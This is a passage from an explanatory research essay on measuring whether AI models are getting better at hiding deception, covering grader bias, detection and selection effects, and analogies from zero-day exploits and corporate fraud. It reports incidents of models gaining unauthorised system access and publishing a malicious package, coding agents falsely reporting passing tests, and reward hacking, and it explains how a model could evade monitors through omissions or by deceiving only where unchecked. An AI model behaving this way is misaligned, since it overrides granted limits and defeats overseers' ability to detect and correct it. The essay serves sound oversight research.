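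The bias depended on the task. On medical conversations, where a majority vote of five models served as the reference, GPT-5 again graded its own answers too generously, but Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded their own answers more harshly than those of other models. Self-preference moved models' overall scores by up to 10 points. A mixed panel of graders reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

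Hiding the model's name from graders may not help much. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare answers in pairs. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader of the same family than from the others. When the researchers accounted for how predictable each grader found the text, the estimated effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity caused the preference, but a grader could respond to familiar phrasing even when the model's name is hidden.

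Other results are less consistent. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in Claude and GPT graders but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared graders' scores with human ratings and found no significant family bias in the three families it tested. A grader may also rate its own family highly because that family's answers are good, which is why *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference against reference judgements of quality.

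It is unclear whether self-preference would raise or lower deception scores. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that count against an answer, and a sophistication rubric consists largely of such criteria, including forging a record or changing a story under questioning. A grader that overlooks these acts by models in its own family would score their deceptions too low. But if a familiar style makes a false account seem more coherent to the grader, it might score the account too high for consistency.

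Researchers can measure the bias by holding the cases fixed and changing the grader. Suppose a Claude grader gives Claude cases an average of 4.6, and graders from other families give the same cases 4.1. On cases from other developers, the Claude grader gives 3.9 and the others give 3.7. The Claude grader scores Claude cases 0.5 points higher than the other graders do, but it also scores other developers' cases 0.2 points higher, which leaves a family effect of 0.3 points. Comparing its 4.6 with its own 3.9 would suggest a bias of 0.7, which includes real differences between the cases. Awuni and colleagues found that this simpler comparison made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, when the corrected effect was 7.6 percentage points for both.

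A constant scoring bias toward one model family cancels out of comparisons between generations if the mix of developers stays the same. But if Claude's share of cases grew from 20% to 60%, scoring Claude cases 0.3 points too high would raise the overall average by 0.12 points, even if the deceptions had not changed.

### Absolute and relative sophistication

The five-part scale measures absolute sophistication, which is what detectors face. A scorer who calls a deception "impressive for a small chatbot" is judging it relative to the model's ability instead. Mixing the two would break invariance, because the same lie would score lower if a more capable model told it.

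Relative sophistication compares a deception with the same model's performance on honest tasks. Planning, tailoring and consistency can also be scored on honest tasks, such as preparing answers to a client's likely objections. When Gemini hid the source of its information about a user, the deception scored 4 out of 6 on these three parts. Suppose, hypothetically, that Gemini also averaged 4 on honest tasks, and that a later model told exactly the same lie but averaged 6. The lie would then have lower relative sophistication for the later model.

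| | Deception | Honest tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Later model | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |

The absolute score measures how hard the deception is to detect, and here it shows no harder problem for detectors. The later model also used a smaller share of its ability for hiding, which is what the ratio measures. The argument about caught cases depends on the absolute score, because a reviewer has to find the lie no matter how capable the model is.

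The ratio of deception scores to honest scores helps explain a rise in the absolute deception score. If deception scores rise from 2 to 4 while honest scores rise from 3 to 6, the ratio stays at 0.67, and deception has improved in proportion to honest performance. A rising ratio would suggest that something had improved deception in particular. A falling ratio is harder to interpret, because models may be using less of their skill to deceive or their best deceptions may be escaping detection.

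The choice of honest tasks affects the comparison. METR found agents much weaker at stealth than at programming, so almost any deception would look half-hearted compared with their programming. Negotiation or teaching would be a fairer comparison, since both involve adapting to what another person knows.

### How much grading error is too much

In the first period of the four-tier example, detectors caught 609 cases, of which 9 (about 1.5%) were elaborate (tier 3). Suppose a new grader recognises all 9 but also wrongly scores one in ten of the other 600 as tier 3. It would report 69 elaborate cases, or 11%, which is about the same share as in the second period, when concealment really had improved and 35 of 315 caught cases were elaborate.

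The error is so damaging because crude cases vastly outnumber elaborate ones. If the grader also missed half of the 9 elaborate cases, the reported share would still be almost 11%. In general, if s is the true share of elaborate cases and f is the fraction of the others that the grader promotes, the reported share is

s + f(1 − s)

A constant error rate does less harm than one that changes between rounds, as it might with a new grader. If the grader scored one in ten of the cruder cases too high in both periods, the reported figures would be 11% in the first and 20% in the second, so the rise would still be visible.

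The shift between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 was 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks. If sophistication scores follow a bell curve and the top 1.5% count as elaborate, an upward shift of the same relative size would raise the elaborate share to about 7.5%, most of the way to 11%.

Anchor cases can expose the problem. If the new grader promotes 10 of 100 anchors known to be crude, its true promotion rate is probably between 5.5% and 17%. Solving the formula for s then puts the true share of elaborate cases between zero and 6%, ignoring chance variation in the 609 cases. That would show that much of the apparent rise was false. If the grader promoted 2 of 20 anchors instead, the upper limit on the share would be about 9%, which is much less informative.

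Perfect grading wouldn't solve the problem of small samples. Five of METR's 44 incidents, or 11%, could have fooled the user even on closer review. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval for a share p among n cases:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 5/44, n = 44 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 5% to 24%. It accounts only for chance variation, and METR didn't draw its incidents at random. Even if 10 of the next 44 incidents were such cases, twice as many as before, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 170 incidents in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 11% to 23%.

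## Why caught cases can grow more elaborate without better concealment

Caught cases can become more elaborate without models getting better at hiding, even if scorers grade every case perfectly. Training may have removed the crude deceptions, detectors may have improved, models may have become more capable overall, or publishers may have picked more striking cases. Researchers can test for each of these explanations.

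### Training that removes crude deceptions first

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that raters or automated checks approve of and penalising the rest. This process can only penalise the deceptions that the raters or checks notice, which are mostly crude. A round of training may therefore remove most simple false claims and leave almost all the elaborate deceptions in place.

In the four-tier example, the models made 600, 300, 90 and 10 attempts in tiers 1 to 4. If training cuts the tier 1 attempts to 200 and changes nothing else, the same detectors catch 160, 120, 9 and 0. The total caught falls from 609 to 289 and the mean tier of caught attempts rises from 1.23 to 1.48, although no attempt is better hidden than before.

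The detectors miss a larger share of the remaining attempts, 52% instead of 39%, because many of the attempts that were easy to catch are gone. But the number they miss falls from 391 to 311, whereas it rose to 685 when concealment improved in the original example.

Some evidence suggests that training works unevenly in this way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review by Rogero (2026), describes an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, in which a model scores well by a route its developers didn't intend. Models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. If elaborate deceptions mostly occur in complex tasks, such training would raise their share of the caught cases. The serious failures that remained after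 OpenAI's anti-scheming training would fit the same pattern if they were the more elaborate ones.

Researchers can check for selective removal by counting elaborate cases as well as measuring their share. In the example, the number of tier 3 cases stays at 9 after the training, and their share rises from 1.5% to 3.1% only because the total has fallen. With better concealment, tier 3 cases rose to 35. Researchers need to divide the count by the amount of use, because doubling the use of the same models would produce 18 tier 3 cases even if their behaviour stayed the same. Small counts also vary by chance, which could explain a rise from 9 to 15 but is very unlikely to explain a rise from 9 to 35.

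A type of failure can make up a growing share of cases even as it becomes less common. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding-agent sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell, but a growing share of them involved inaccurate self-reports, such as a claim that failing tests had passed. Inaccurate reports per message could therefore have risen or fallen. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 50 per thousand messages while the share involving inaccurate reports rose from 20% to 30%, those reports would have fallen from 20 to 15 per thousand messages.

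Tang and colleagues found that developers pushed back about 13 times per hundred messages when the agent worked inside a code editor, and about 5 times when it worked from the command line. Command-line sessions were concentrated late in the period, so the shift towards them would lower the overall rate even if neither kind of session had changed. False reports make up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (27%, against 20% in editor sessions). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the rise in that share was no longer statistically significant in either. Command-line users tend to delegate broader tasks, so a count per task could show a different trend from a count per message.

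### Better detectors

A new monitor can find elaborate deceptions that the old one would have missed. Suppose selective training has left 200, 300, 90 and 10 attempts in tiers 1 to 4, and a better monitor raises the chance of catching a tier 3 attempt from 0.1 to 0.39. The monitor then catches 160, 120, 35 and 0 attempts, the same counts that better concealment produced.

| Change since period 1 | Attempts, tiers 1 to 4 | Caught, tiers 1 to 4 | Missed |
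|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600, 300, 90, 10 | 480, 120, 9, 0 | 391 |
| Better concealment | 200, 300, 350, 150 | 160, 120, 35, 0 | 685 |
| Training removes crude attempts | 200, 300, 90, 10 | 160, 120, 9, 0 | 311 |
| Training removes crude attempts and detectors improve | 200, 300, 90, 10 | 160, 120, 35, 0 | 285 |

Sorting the caught cases into tiers can't show whether concealment improved or selective training was combined with better detectors, because the counts in each tier are the same either way. But the detectors miss 685 deceptions in one situation and 285 in the other.

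If the detectors improved and the models stayed the same, the number of caught cases would rise slightly, from 609 to 635. But a fall in the count doesn't prove that the models changed, because detectors can get better at finding elaborate deceptions while getting worse at finding crude ones. For instance, users may stop reporting trivial false claims once they get used to them. If the chance of catching a tier 1 attempt fell from 0.8 to 0.27 while the chance for tier 3 rose to 0.39, the original 1,000 attempts would also produce about 160, 120, 35 and 0 cases.

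OpenAI says the monitor for its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as incidents that people might have missed, according to IT Brief Australia, a technology news site. Over five months and tens of millions of agent runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests, and none triggered the highest level. If employees' reports from one year were compared with the monitor's alerts from the next, the results would reflect the change in detector as well as any change in the models.

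Detection also improves when people have a reason to look. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 stored transcripts to find them.

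That scan missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. Anthropic says the models didn't try to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, so the incidents aren't examples of caught deception. But anyone comparing model generations in early August would have wrongly counted none for Opus 4.6.

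Researchers can test whether a rise comes from the detectors by running the old and new detectors on the same stored transcripts. In the example, the old detector would find 35 tier 3 cases in the period 2 transcripts if concealment had improved, but only 9 if the extra cases came from a better detector. If the new detector is better at finding tier 3 attempts, it should also find about 35 in the period 1 transcripts, where the old one found 9.

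Anthropic did something similar when it tested its newer monitors on the stored incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A developer that switched between these monitors would therefore catch a different set of cases even if the models' behaviour stayed the same.

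Rerunning detectors can't recover deceptions that leave no sign in the transcript. METR (2025) warns of this limit in MALT, its dataset of transcripts of agents behaving badly, and says that some sandbagging is probably undetectable from transcripts. Stored transcripts also don't show what an agent would have done if a live monitor had blocked it. Researchers can't rerun past user reporting either, but they can give the old transcripts to new reviewers.

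### Growth in general ability

More capable models may deceive more elaborately because they do everything more elaborately. Apollo Research describes them as more strategic about achieving their goals "across the board", and counts deception as one example.

The Claude Mythos 5 incident shows how much planning an agent can do without trying to hide anything. Anthropic's partner had asked the model to retrieve a secret from a target machine as an exercise. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. The model wanted to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and needed an email address to open an account. Registering the address required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. It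 then published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

A scorer who rated the whole episode would give it full marks for planning, although none of the planning served to deceive anyone. If the model had added one crude lie about its progress, the case might have looked like a highly sophisticated deception. Scorers are more likely to make this mistake on long tasks, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

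Obstacles can also make a model's behaviour more elaborate. Rogero describes agents that search the web for leaked answers to a test, then search the test's source code, and then try other sites if someone blocks access to the code. Testers who close the easy routes may therefore record more complicated cheating from a model that hasn't changed.

The people who look hardest for deception may also set unusual tasks. Redwood Research's post on misalignment draws on a researcher's own use of AI, often on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. The researcher warns that misalignment is probably more common and more visible in this work than in typical use. If these observers give each new model harder work, the deceptions they catch will become more complicated.

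Researchers can score the planning in both hidden and open rule-breaking to check whether open cases became more elaborate over the same period. If both changed equally, greater general ability or longer tasks are enough to explain the rise. If hidden cases changed much more, something has probably improved deception in particular. Open rule-breaking is a better comparison than honest work in one respect, because it can arise under the same pressures as hidden rule-breaking, such as a task that the agent can't finish within the rules.

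Comparing averages for deception and open rule-breaking can mislead because detectors filter hidden cases more than open ones. In the four-tier example, the mean tier rose by 0.94 among all attempts but by only 0.38 among caught cases. If open rule-breaking changed in the same way and observers saw every case of it, an analyst comparing the averages would wrongly conclude that deception had improved less. The ratio of tier 2 to tier 1 cases is a fairer measure because it triples both among all attempts and among caught cases.

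METR's catalogue has separate scores for overreach and deception, so it is a natural place to try this, but at most 19 of its 44 incidents could serve as examples of open overreach, too few to compare several generations of models.

It can also be hard to decide whether a case was open. Claude Mythos 5 left the evidence of its actions in place, but it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it wasn't. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements sometimes didn't match its internal state. Scorers should leave ambiguous cases like this out of the comparison, or run it both with and without them.

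Even if elaboration grows equally in open and hidden cases, concealment may have improved too, because a model that gets better at everything may also get better at hiding. Equal growth would only show that the extra elaboration doesn't need a special explanation. To tell whether concealment had improved, researchers would need other evidence, such as how close the deceptions came to escaping notice.

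### Selection by publishers

Most researchers see only the caught cases that a laboratory, an evaluator or a journalist chose to publish. Publication is a second filter, and it works in the same way as detection. If r(x) is the chance that someone publishes a caught case in tier x, the share of published cases in that tier is proportional to

r(x) w(x) p(x)

where w(x) is again the detection probability and p(x) the share of attempts. If r(x) stays the same, it cancels out of a comparison between periods, but if publishers change their standards, it doesn't.

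Suppose detectors catch 480, 120 and 9 cases in tiers 1 to 3 every year. In the first year, publishers report 5% of the tier 1 cases, 10% of the tier 2 cases and all of the tier 3 cases. Readers see 24, 12 and 9 cases, with a mean tier of 1.67. In the second year, the models and detectors are the same, but publishers have lost interest in simple false claims and report only 2.5% of the tier 1 cases. Readers now see 12, 12 and 9 cases, and the mean tier rises to 1.91.

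Such a shift in standards is plausible, because reporters may lose interest in agents that invent test results after covering many such cases. Incident databases that rely on news reports would then record fewer simple cases. A case can also take months to enter a database, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues note, so the record for the newest models may be incomplete. If the striking cases enter first, those models' deception will look more sophisticated than it is.

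Collecting posts directly from X removes journalists' selection of cases, but the sample still depends on what users choose to post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested whether growing interest in the subject could explain the rise in incidents. Between the first and last months of their study, incidents increased by a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the initial screening increased by a factor of 1.7 and posts that mentioned AI along with a negative reaction increased by a factor of 1.3. A general rise in posting is therefore not enough to explain the increase in incidents, which could still reflect heavier use of agents or a change in which cases people found worth posting.

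Researchers can check for selection by asking publishers for every caught case, or for a random sample, under a fixed reporting rule. In the four-tier example, a random sample of 200 cases from each period would include about 3 cases from tier 3 in period 1 and about 22 in period 2. If the published cases have become more elaborate but the random samples haven't, the publishers' choices explain the rise.

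Anthropic plans to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. This would make its later reports easier to compare with one another, but the first of them may differ from earlier reports because the criteria changed. To compare reports from before and after the change, the company would have to apply the new criteria to its older cases.

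Another approach is to score every session in a collection, whether or not anyone complained about it. The AI research lab Transluce did this for 8,600 coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection that Tang and colleagues also used, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. A language model applied the same rubric to each session, and a second model challenged the cases the first had marked as severe. In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, in which an agent seriously misrepresents how complete or well tested its work is. In 1.9% of sessions, an agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission.

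Because these figures are rates per session, they would also help detect selective removal. They don't yet support comparisons between models, since Transluce warns that each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A case could also count as severe because of its consequences rather than how the agent deceived anyone. A better comparison would draw sessions at random for each model and record the consequences separately from the method of deception. Even then, the developers in SWE-chat, who had agreed to make their sessions public, may not be typical users.

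### How much a rise should change the odds

Without these checks, a rise in the sophistication of caught cases is weak evidence of better concealment. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how weak:

odds after the rise = odds before × (probability of a rise if concealment improved / probability of a rise otherwise)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of caught cases growing more elaborate is 0.6 if concealment has improved and 0.4 if it hasn't. Seeing them do so would then multiply the odds that concealment has improved by 1.5. An initial probability of 50% would become 60%, and one of 20% would become about 27%.

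The figure of 0.4 is an average over several explanations. The four discussed above would produce a rise quite often, while a uniform alignment gain, in which models deceive less in every tier, would produce one only by chance.

| Explanation | Probability before the rise | Probability of a rise under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better concealment | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.300 |
| Uniform alignment gain | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
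| Any of the four others | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |

The products add up to 0.5, of which better concealment accounts for 0.3, or 60%. If the checks rule out the four other explanations completely, the remaining products add up to 0.325, and the probability of better concealment rises from 60% to 92%. If the checks would miss these explanations one time in five, the probability rises to 83%. In this example, the checks provide much stronger evidence of better concealment than the rise itself does.

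The calculation treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but several may be true at once. For example, concealment and detection may both have improved, and we would then need to estimate how much each contributed to caught cases becoming more elaborate.

Several reports of a rise may also share a cause. If three catalogues each showed a rise because agents were doing longer tasks, the second and third would add almost nothing to the first. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each catalogue, which takes even odds to 77%, would then overstate the evidence.

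## Why better concealment can leave caught cases unchanged

Caught cases can look the same as before, or cruder, while models get better at hiding deception. Suppose a developer records fewer deceptions and finds no change in their mix. Under the probabilities used above to illustrate Bayes' rule, caught cases do not become more elaborate 40% of the time if concealment has improved, 90% of the time if alignment has improved uniformly, and 30% of the time under the other explanations. This finding therefore lowers the probability that concealment has improved only from 50% to 40%.

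### When nobody sees the top tier

In the four-tier example, the detectors never catch a tier 4 attempt. The table compares period 1 with three possible versions of period 2.

| Change since period 1 | Attempts, tiers 1 to 4 | Caught, tiers 1 to 4 | Missed | Mean tier of caught cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600, 300, 90, 10 | 480, 120, 9, 0 | 391 | 1.23 |
| Uniform alignment gain | 310, 155, 47, 5 | 248, 62, 5, 0 | 202 | 1.23 |
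| Attempts from every lower tier move to tier 4 | 310, 155, 47, 488 | 248, 62, 5, 0 | 685 | 1.23 |
| Attempts from tiers 2 and 3 move to tier 4 | 600, 100, 10, 290 | 480, 40, 1, 0 | 479 | 1.08 |

If attempts from every lower tier move to tier 4, the models still make 1,000 attempts, compared with 517 after the uniform alignment gain. An observer finds about 315 cases with a mean tier of 1.23 in both scenarios, so an unchanged mix of tiers among caught cases doesn't establish that the models have become more honest.

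When attempts leave every lower tier, the shift from crude to elaborate satisfies the likelihood-ratio condition. Compared with period 1, there are about half as many attempts in each of tiers 1 to 3 and almost 49 times as many in tier 4. But the premise that detectors still catch some of the elaborate attempts fails, because all the growth is in tier 4, where they catch nothing. Wald had the same problem with an area where returning planes showed no hits.

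Caught cases can even become cruder on average while attempts overall become more sophisticated. If 200 attempts from tier 2 and 80 from tier 3 move to tier 4, the mean tier of all attempts rises from 1.51 to 1.99, but the mean tier of caught cases falls from 1.23 to 1.08. Tier 1 makes up 92% of caught cases instead of 79%, because many of the moderately sophisticated attempts have moved beyond detection. This shift also violates the likelihood-ratio condition. Tier 1 has as many attempts as in period 1, but tier 2 has a third as many and tier 3 a ninth, so attempts became cruder within the detectable tiers.

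A tier can be nearly invisible even if detectors sometimes catch attempts in it. If they caught 1% of tier 4 attempts, 488 attempts would produce about five cases, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%. If they caught 0.1%, they would find none 61% of the time. At that rate, even one tier 4 case would be strong evidence that the tier now held many attempts, because the five attempts left after a uniform alignment gain would produce a case only about 0.5% of the time.

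### Simple deceptions that are hard to find

The best-hidden deception may be an omission, such as leaving an unfavourable result out of a report. An agent can do this with little planning and no false story to maintain, and a reviewer has no false statement to check. Such a case might score one point out of ten on the five-part scale.

Corporate fraud offers a clear example. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) describe a shareholder lawsuit against the auction house Sotheby's, which had fixed prices with its rival Christie's. Sotheby's had not broken any accounting rule, but shareholders sued because it had failed to disclose that much of its revenue depended on the price fixing. Of the securities fraud cases the same researchers had collected earlier, 35% were similar failures to disclose an underlying legal violation.

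AI auditors have trouble with passive behaviour too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which testers instructed Claude models to behave in odd ways and an automated auditing agent looked for the oddities. The agent succeeded in seven of ten trials. One of the three failures involved a model that passively held back on research, which looked much like an ordinary lack of ability.

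Suppose that half of the attempts in every tier of the example become omissions, which scorers put in tier 1 and detectors catch 5% of the time. Tier 1 then has 300 of the original false claims, of which detectors catch 240, and 500 omissions, of which they catch 25. They also catch 60 cases in tier 2 and about 5 in tier 3. The number of caught cases falls from 609 to about 330, and their mean tier falls only from 1.23 to 1.21, although the models deceive as often as before.

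The premise that better concealment makes attempts more elaborate no longer holds. The detection probability also stops canceling, because the same detectors now catch 33% of tier 1 attempts instead of 80%. Scorers can reduce this problem by recording omissions separately from false statements, so that each tier contains attempts of similar difficulty.

### Deceiving only where nobody checks

A model might also deceive only when it expects not to be checked. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle decide that it can't risk getting caught, and so do nothing harmful or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for months after release. Good behaviour in high-stakes work would therefore not be enough to show that a model is aligned.

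Better concealment can leave the mix of caught cases exactly the same. Suppose a model recognises 48% of the checks that would have caught it, whatever the tier, and deceives elsewhere instead. The detectors then catch 52% as many cases in every tier, about 315 in total, and the mean tier stays at 1.23. An alignment gain that reduced deception equally in every tier would give the same result. With better concealment, the detectors are unchanged but less likely to catch an attempt, because the model now chooses where to make it. Evaluation awareness can have this effect in staged tests.

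Anthropic considers this strategy very unlikely in models up to Claude Opus 4.6 because it would expect a model to fail visibly at concealment before mastering it. Mythos Preview is more capable, but it didn't reliably pick the best opportunities for a covert task in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic also argues that a model that attacks once will probably attack again. If a model acts with probability p at each of n opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it acts exactly once is

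np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the model attacks exactly once is highest when p is 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% when n is large. The model is therefore more likely to attack either never or at least twice, and repeated attacks give a monitor more than one chance to catch it. However, the calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. A model that can tell where the checks are might make all its attacks in unchecked places, and repetition would not expose it.

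### Older models that stay in use

Developers and users rarely switch to a new model all at once, so a catalogue that combines all models may mostly contain deceptions by older ones. Suppose old and new models each make 500 attempts. The old ones follow the pattern of period 1 in the example, and the new ones follow the original pattern of better concealment, with 100, 150, 175 and 75 attempts in the four tiers. The old models make half of the attempts but account for 66% of the 462 caught cases. The mean tier of the caught cases is 1.35, compared with 1.60 when only the new models are in use. If the new models' attempts were all in tier 4, every caught case would come from an old model and the mean would stay at 1.23.

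Something similar happens with zero-day exploits, attacks through software flaws the maker has not yet fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, keeps a public record of them. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, counts four against Internet Explorer in 2021, matching the highest number for any year since the record began in 2014, even though fewer and fewer people were using the browser. Attackers could still use it to get into Windows computers whose owners preferred another browser.

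Ending support for an old product can also change the mix of cases that are caught. In 2019, 75% of known zero-day exploits against Windows targeted the Win32k component. Six of those eight Win32k exploits targeted older versions of Windows and did not work against the latest version of Windows 10. As the older versions went out of support, Win32k's share fell to 20% in 2021. Similarly, if a developer retires an old model that supplied most of the crude deceptions, the remaining cases may become more elaborate without any change in the newer models. Recording the exact model behind each case lets researchers compare generations.

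### The zero-day exploits of 2021

Project Zero's data also show why an unchanged mix of caught cases is hard to interpret. In 2021, security researchers and software companies detected and disclosed 58 zero-day exploits, up from 25 in 2020. The previous high was 28, in 2015.

Stone attributes most of the rise to better detection and disclosure, not to more attacks. The number of people and organisations credited with reporting exploits rose from 10 to 20. Companies found 17 exploits against their own products, up from 5 the year before. Apple and Android had also just begun stating in their security notices whether attackers had used a flaw. Twelve of the 58 exploits had anonymous reporters, and the public would probably never have heard of them without these disclosures. Even without them, the count would have been 46.

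The techniques barely changed. Of the 58 exploits, 39 relied on memory corruption flaws, which attackers have used for decades. Only two seemed new to Stone, and both were part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones through Apple's messaging service.

One explanation is that attackers don't need new techniques while the old ones work. Another is that defenders find familiar techniques because those are the ones they know how to detect. Stone thinks public security research supports the first explanation for most attacks, but would still have expected a few more surprises. The record also contained only two exploits against messaging apps since 2014, though they are obvious targets, and none against cloud services or the wifi chips in phones. Stone could not tell whether such attacks had gone undetected or companies had kept quiet about them.

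Some sophistication may have been invisible even in the exploits that defenders found. An exploit consists of a flaw and a method of using it, but only 5 of the 58 had a public sample of the attack code, so in most cases Stone could judge only the flaw. In the more technically impressive part of FORCEDENTRY, the flaw was of a common type, but the method of exploiting it stood out. If Stone had known only about the flaw, this exploit would have looked like the others. A scorer who sees an agent's false claim but not how the agent supported it has the same problem.

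The unchanged mix is still mildly reassuring, because the share of new techniques should have grown if the better detectors had uncovered many inventive exploits. But that reasoning applies only to the products that defenders were watching. The number of detected exploits also more than doubled, so this evidence differs from a falling count of AI deceptions.

Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 41 exploits for 2022, down 40% from 69 in 2021, but warns that the drop isn't a clear-cut win for security. Stone's earlier review had counted only 58 for 2021, and the other 11 were presumably added as more cases came to light. Against the original 58, the drop would have been 29%.

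### What the fall of Arthur Andersen revealed about hidden fraud

A sudden increase in scrutiny can show how much the usual detectors miss. In late 2001, the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen, and all of them had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) also had strong reasons to examine these companies' accounts.

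Dyck and colleagues compared 353 large companies that were Andersen clients in 2001 with 2,404 others. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies didn't know the extra scrutiny was coming when they committed these frauds, so it couldn't have deterred them.

The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that fraud was equally common in both groups before the scandal. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients. If F is the share of companies that committed fraud and w is the usual detection probability, the share caught is F among former Andersen clients and wF among the others. Dividing the second by the first cancels F:

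w = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, if investigators expose fraud at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies, the usual detectors catch a third of all frauds.

| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors detected | 21 | 0.29 |
| Corrections to published accounts, except clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
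| All securities fraud lawsuits in the sample | 63 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement releases by the US securities regulator | 59 | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because auditors' incentives had changed more directly than those of other detectors. Together, these measures give a detection probability of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so about two frauds go undetected for every one that is caught. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate that 10% of large companies were committing such fraud, detected or not, with an interval from 7% to 14%. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled the lawsuits before any verdict.

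Two comparisons support the first assumption, despite Andersen's reputation. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounts from 1998 to 2000, once the researchers adjusted for differences such as industry and size. From 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, detected fraud did not differ significantly between the two groups.

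The second assumption is probably false, so the estimate of hidden fraud is a lower bound. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of frauds at former Andersen clients, the usual detection probability would be about 0.26 instead of 0.33. The assumption is especially weak for omissions, because Dyck and colleagues think it unlikely that even the extra scrutiny exposed every failure to disclose. Increased scrutiny of other companies after Enron would also make the estimate too low.

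An AI developer could make a similar comparison by reviewing a random sample of an agent's work much more deeply. Random sampling would make the first assumption true on average. Suppose the usual detectors find 9 tier 3 deceptions per million tasks and the deeper review finds 72 per million. The usual detectors then catch at most 9/72, or 12.5%, of tier 3 deceptions. If neither finds any tier 4 deceptions, the ratio is 0/0 and the method gives no estimate for that tier.

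Anthropic's 2026 searches of stored transcripts were also a change in scrutiny, but they can't show how likely deception is to be detected, because they had no comparison group and the incidents they found weren't deceptions.

### Planted deceptions

Testers can also measure detection directly by planting deceptions of known tier among ordinary work. The share that the detectors find in each tier estimates the detection probability for that tier. Dividing the number of real cases caught in that tier by this probability estimates the number of real attempts. If testers repeat this in every period, they can also see whether the detectors have changed.

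Planted cases can distinguish the two situations that produced the same caught cases. If the detectors find 20 of 100 planted tier 4 deceptions, 488 real attempts should produce about 98 caught cases. Catching none would make more than about 15 real attempts unlikely. But if the detectors find none of the 100 planted cases, their true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%, and catching no real tier 4 cases would set no upper limit on the number of attempts.

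Anthropic has run several exercises of this type with whole models instead of single deceptions. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), for example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs from these results and classified all five models correctly.

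Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. That model had learned from examples of blatant sabotage, while the two it missed had learned from subtler examples. The agent usually flagged the clear evidence in those two models' individual transcripts, but lost it when averaging its scores and summarising thousands of transcripts. A count based on the agent's summaries would therefore have left out the subtler models, even though the agent had noticed their behaviour.

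Treutlein and colleagues also describe the main limit of their result. They had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the exercise measures how well an audit finds open sabotage, not what happens in the higher tiers.

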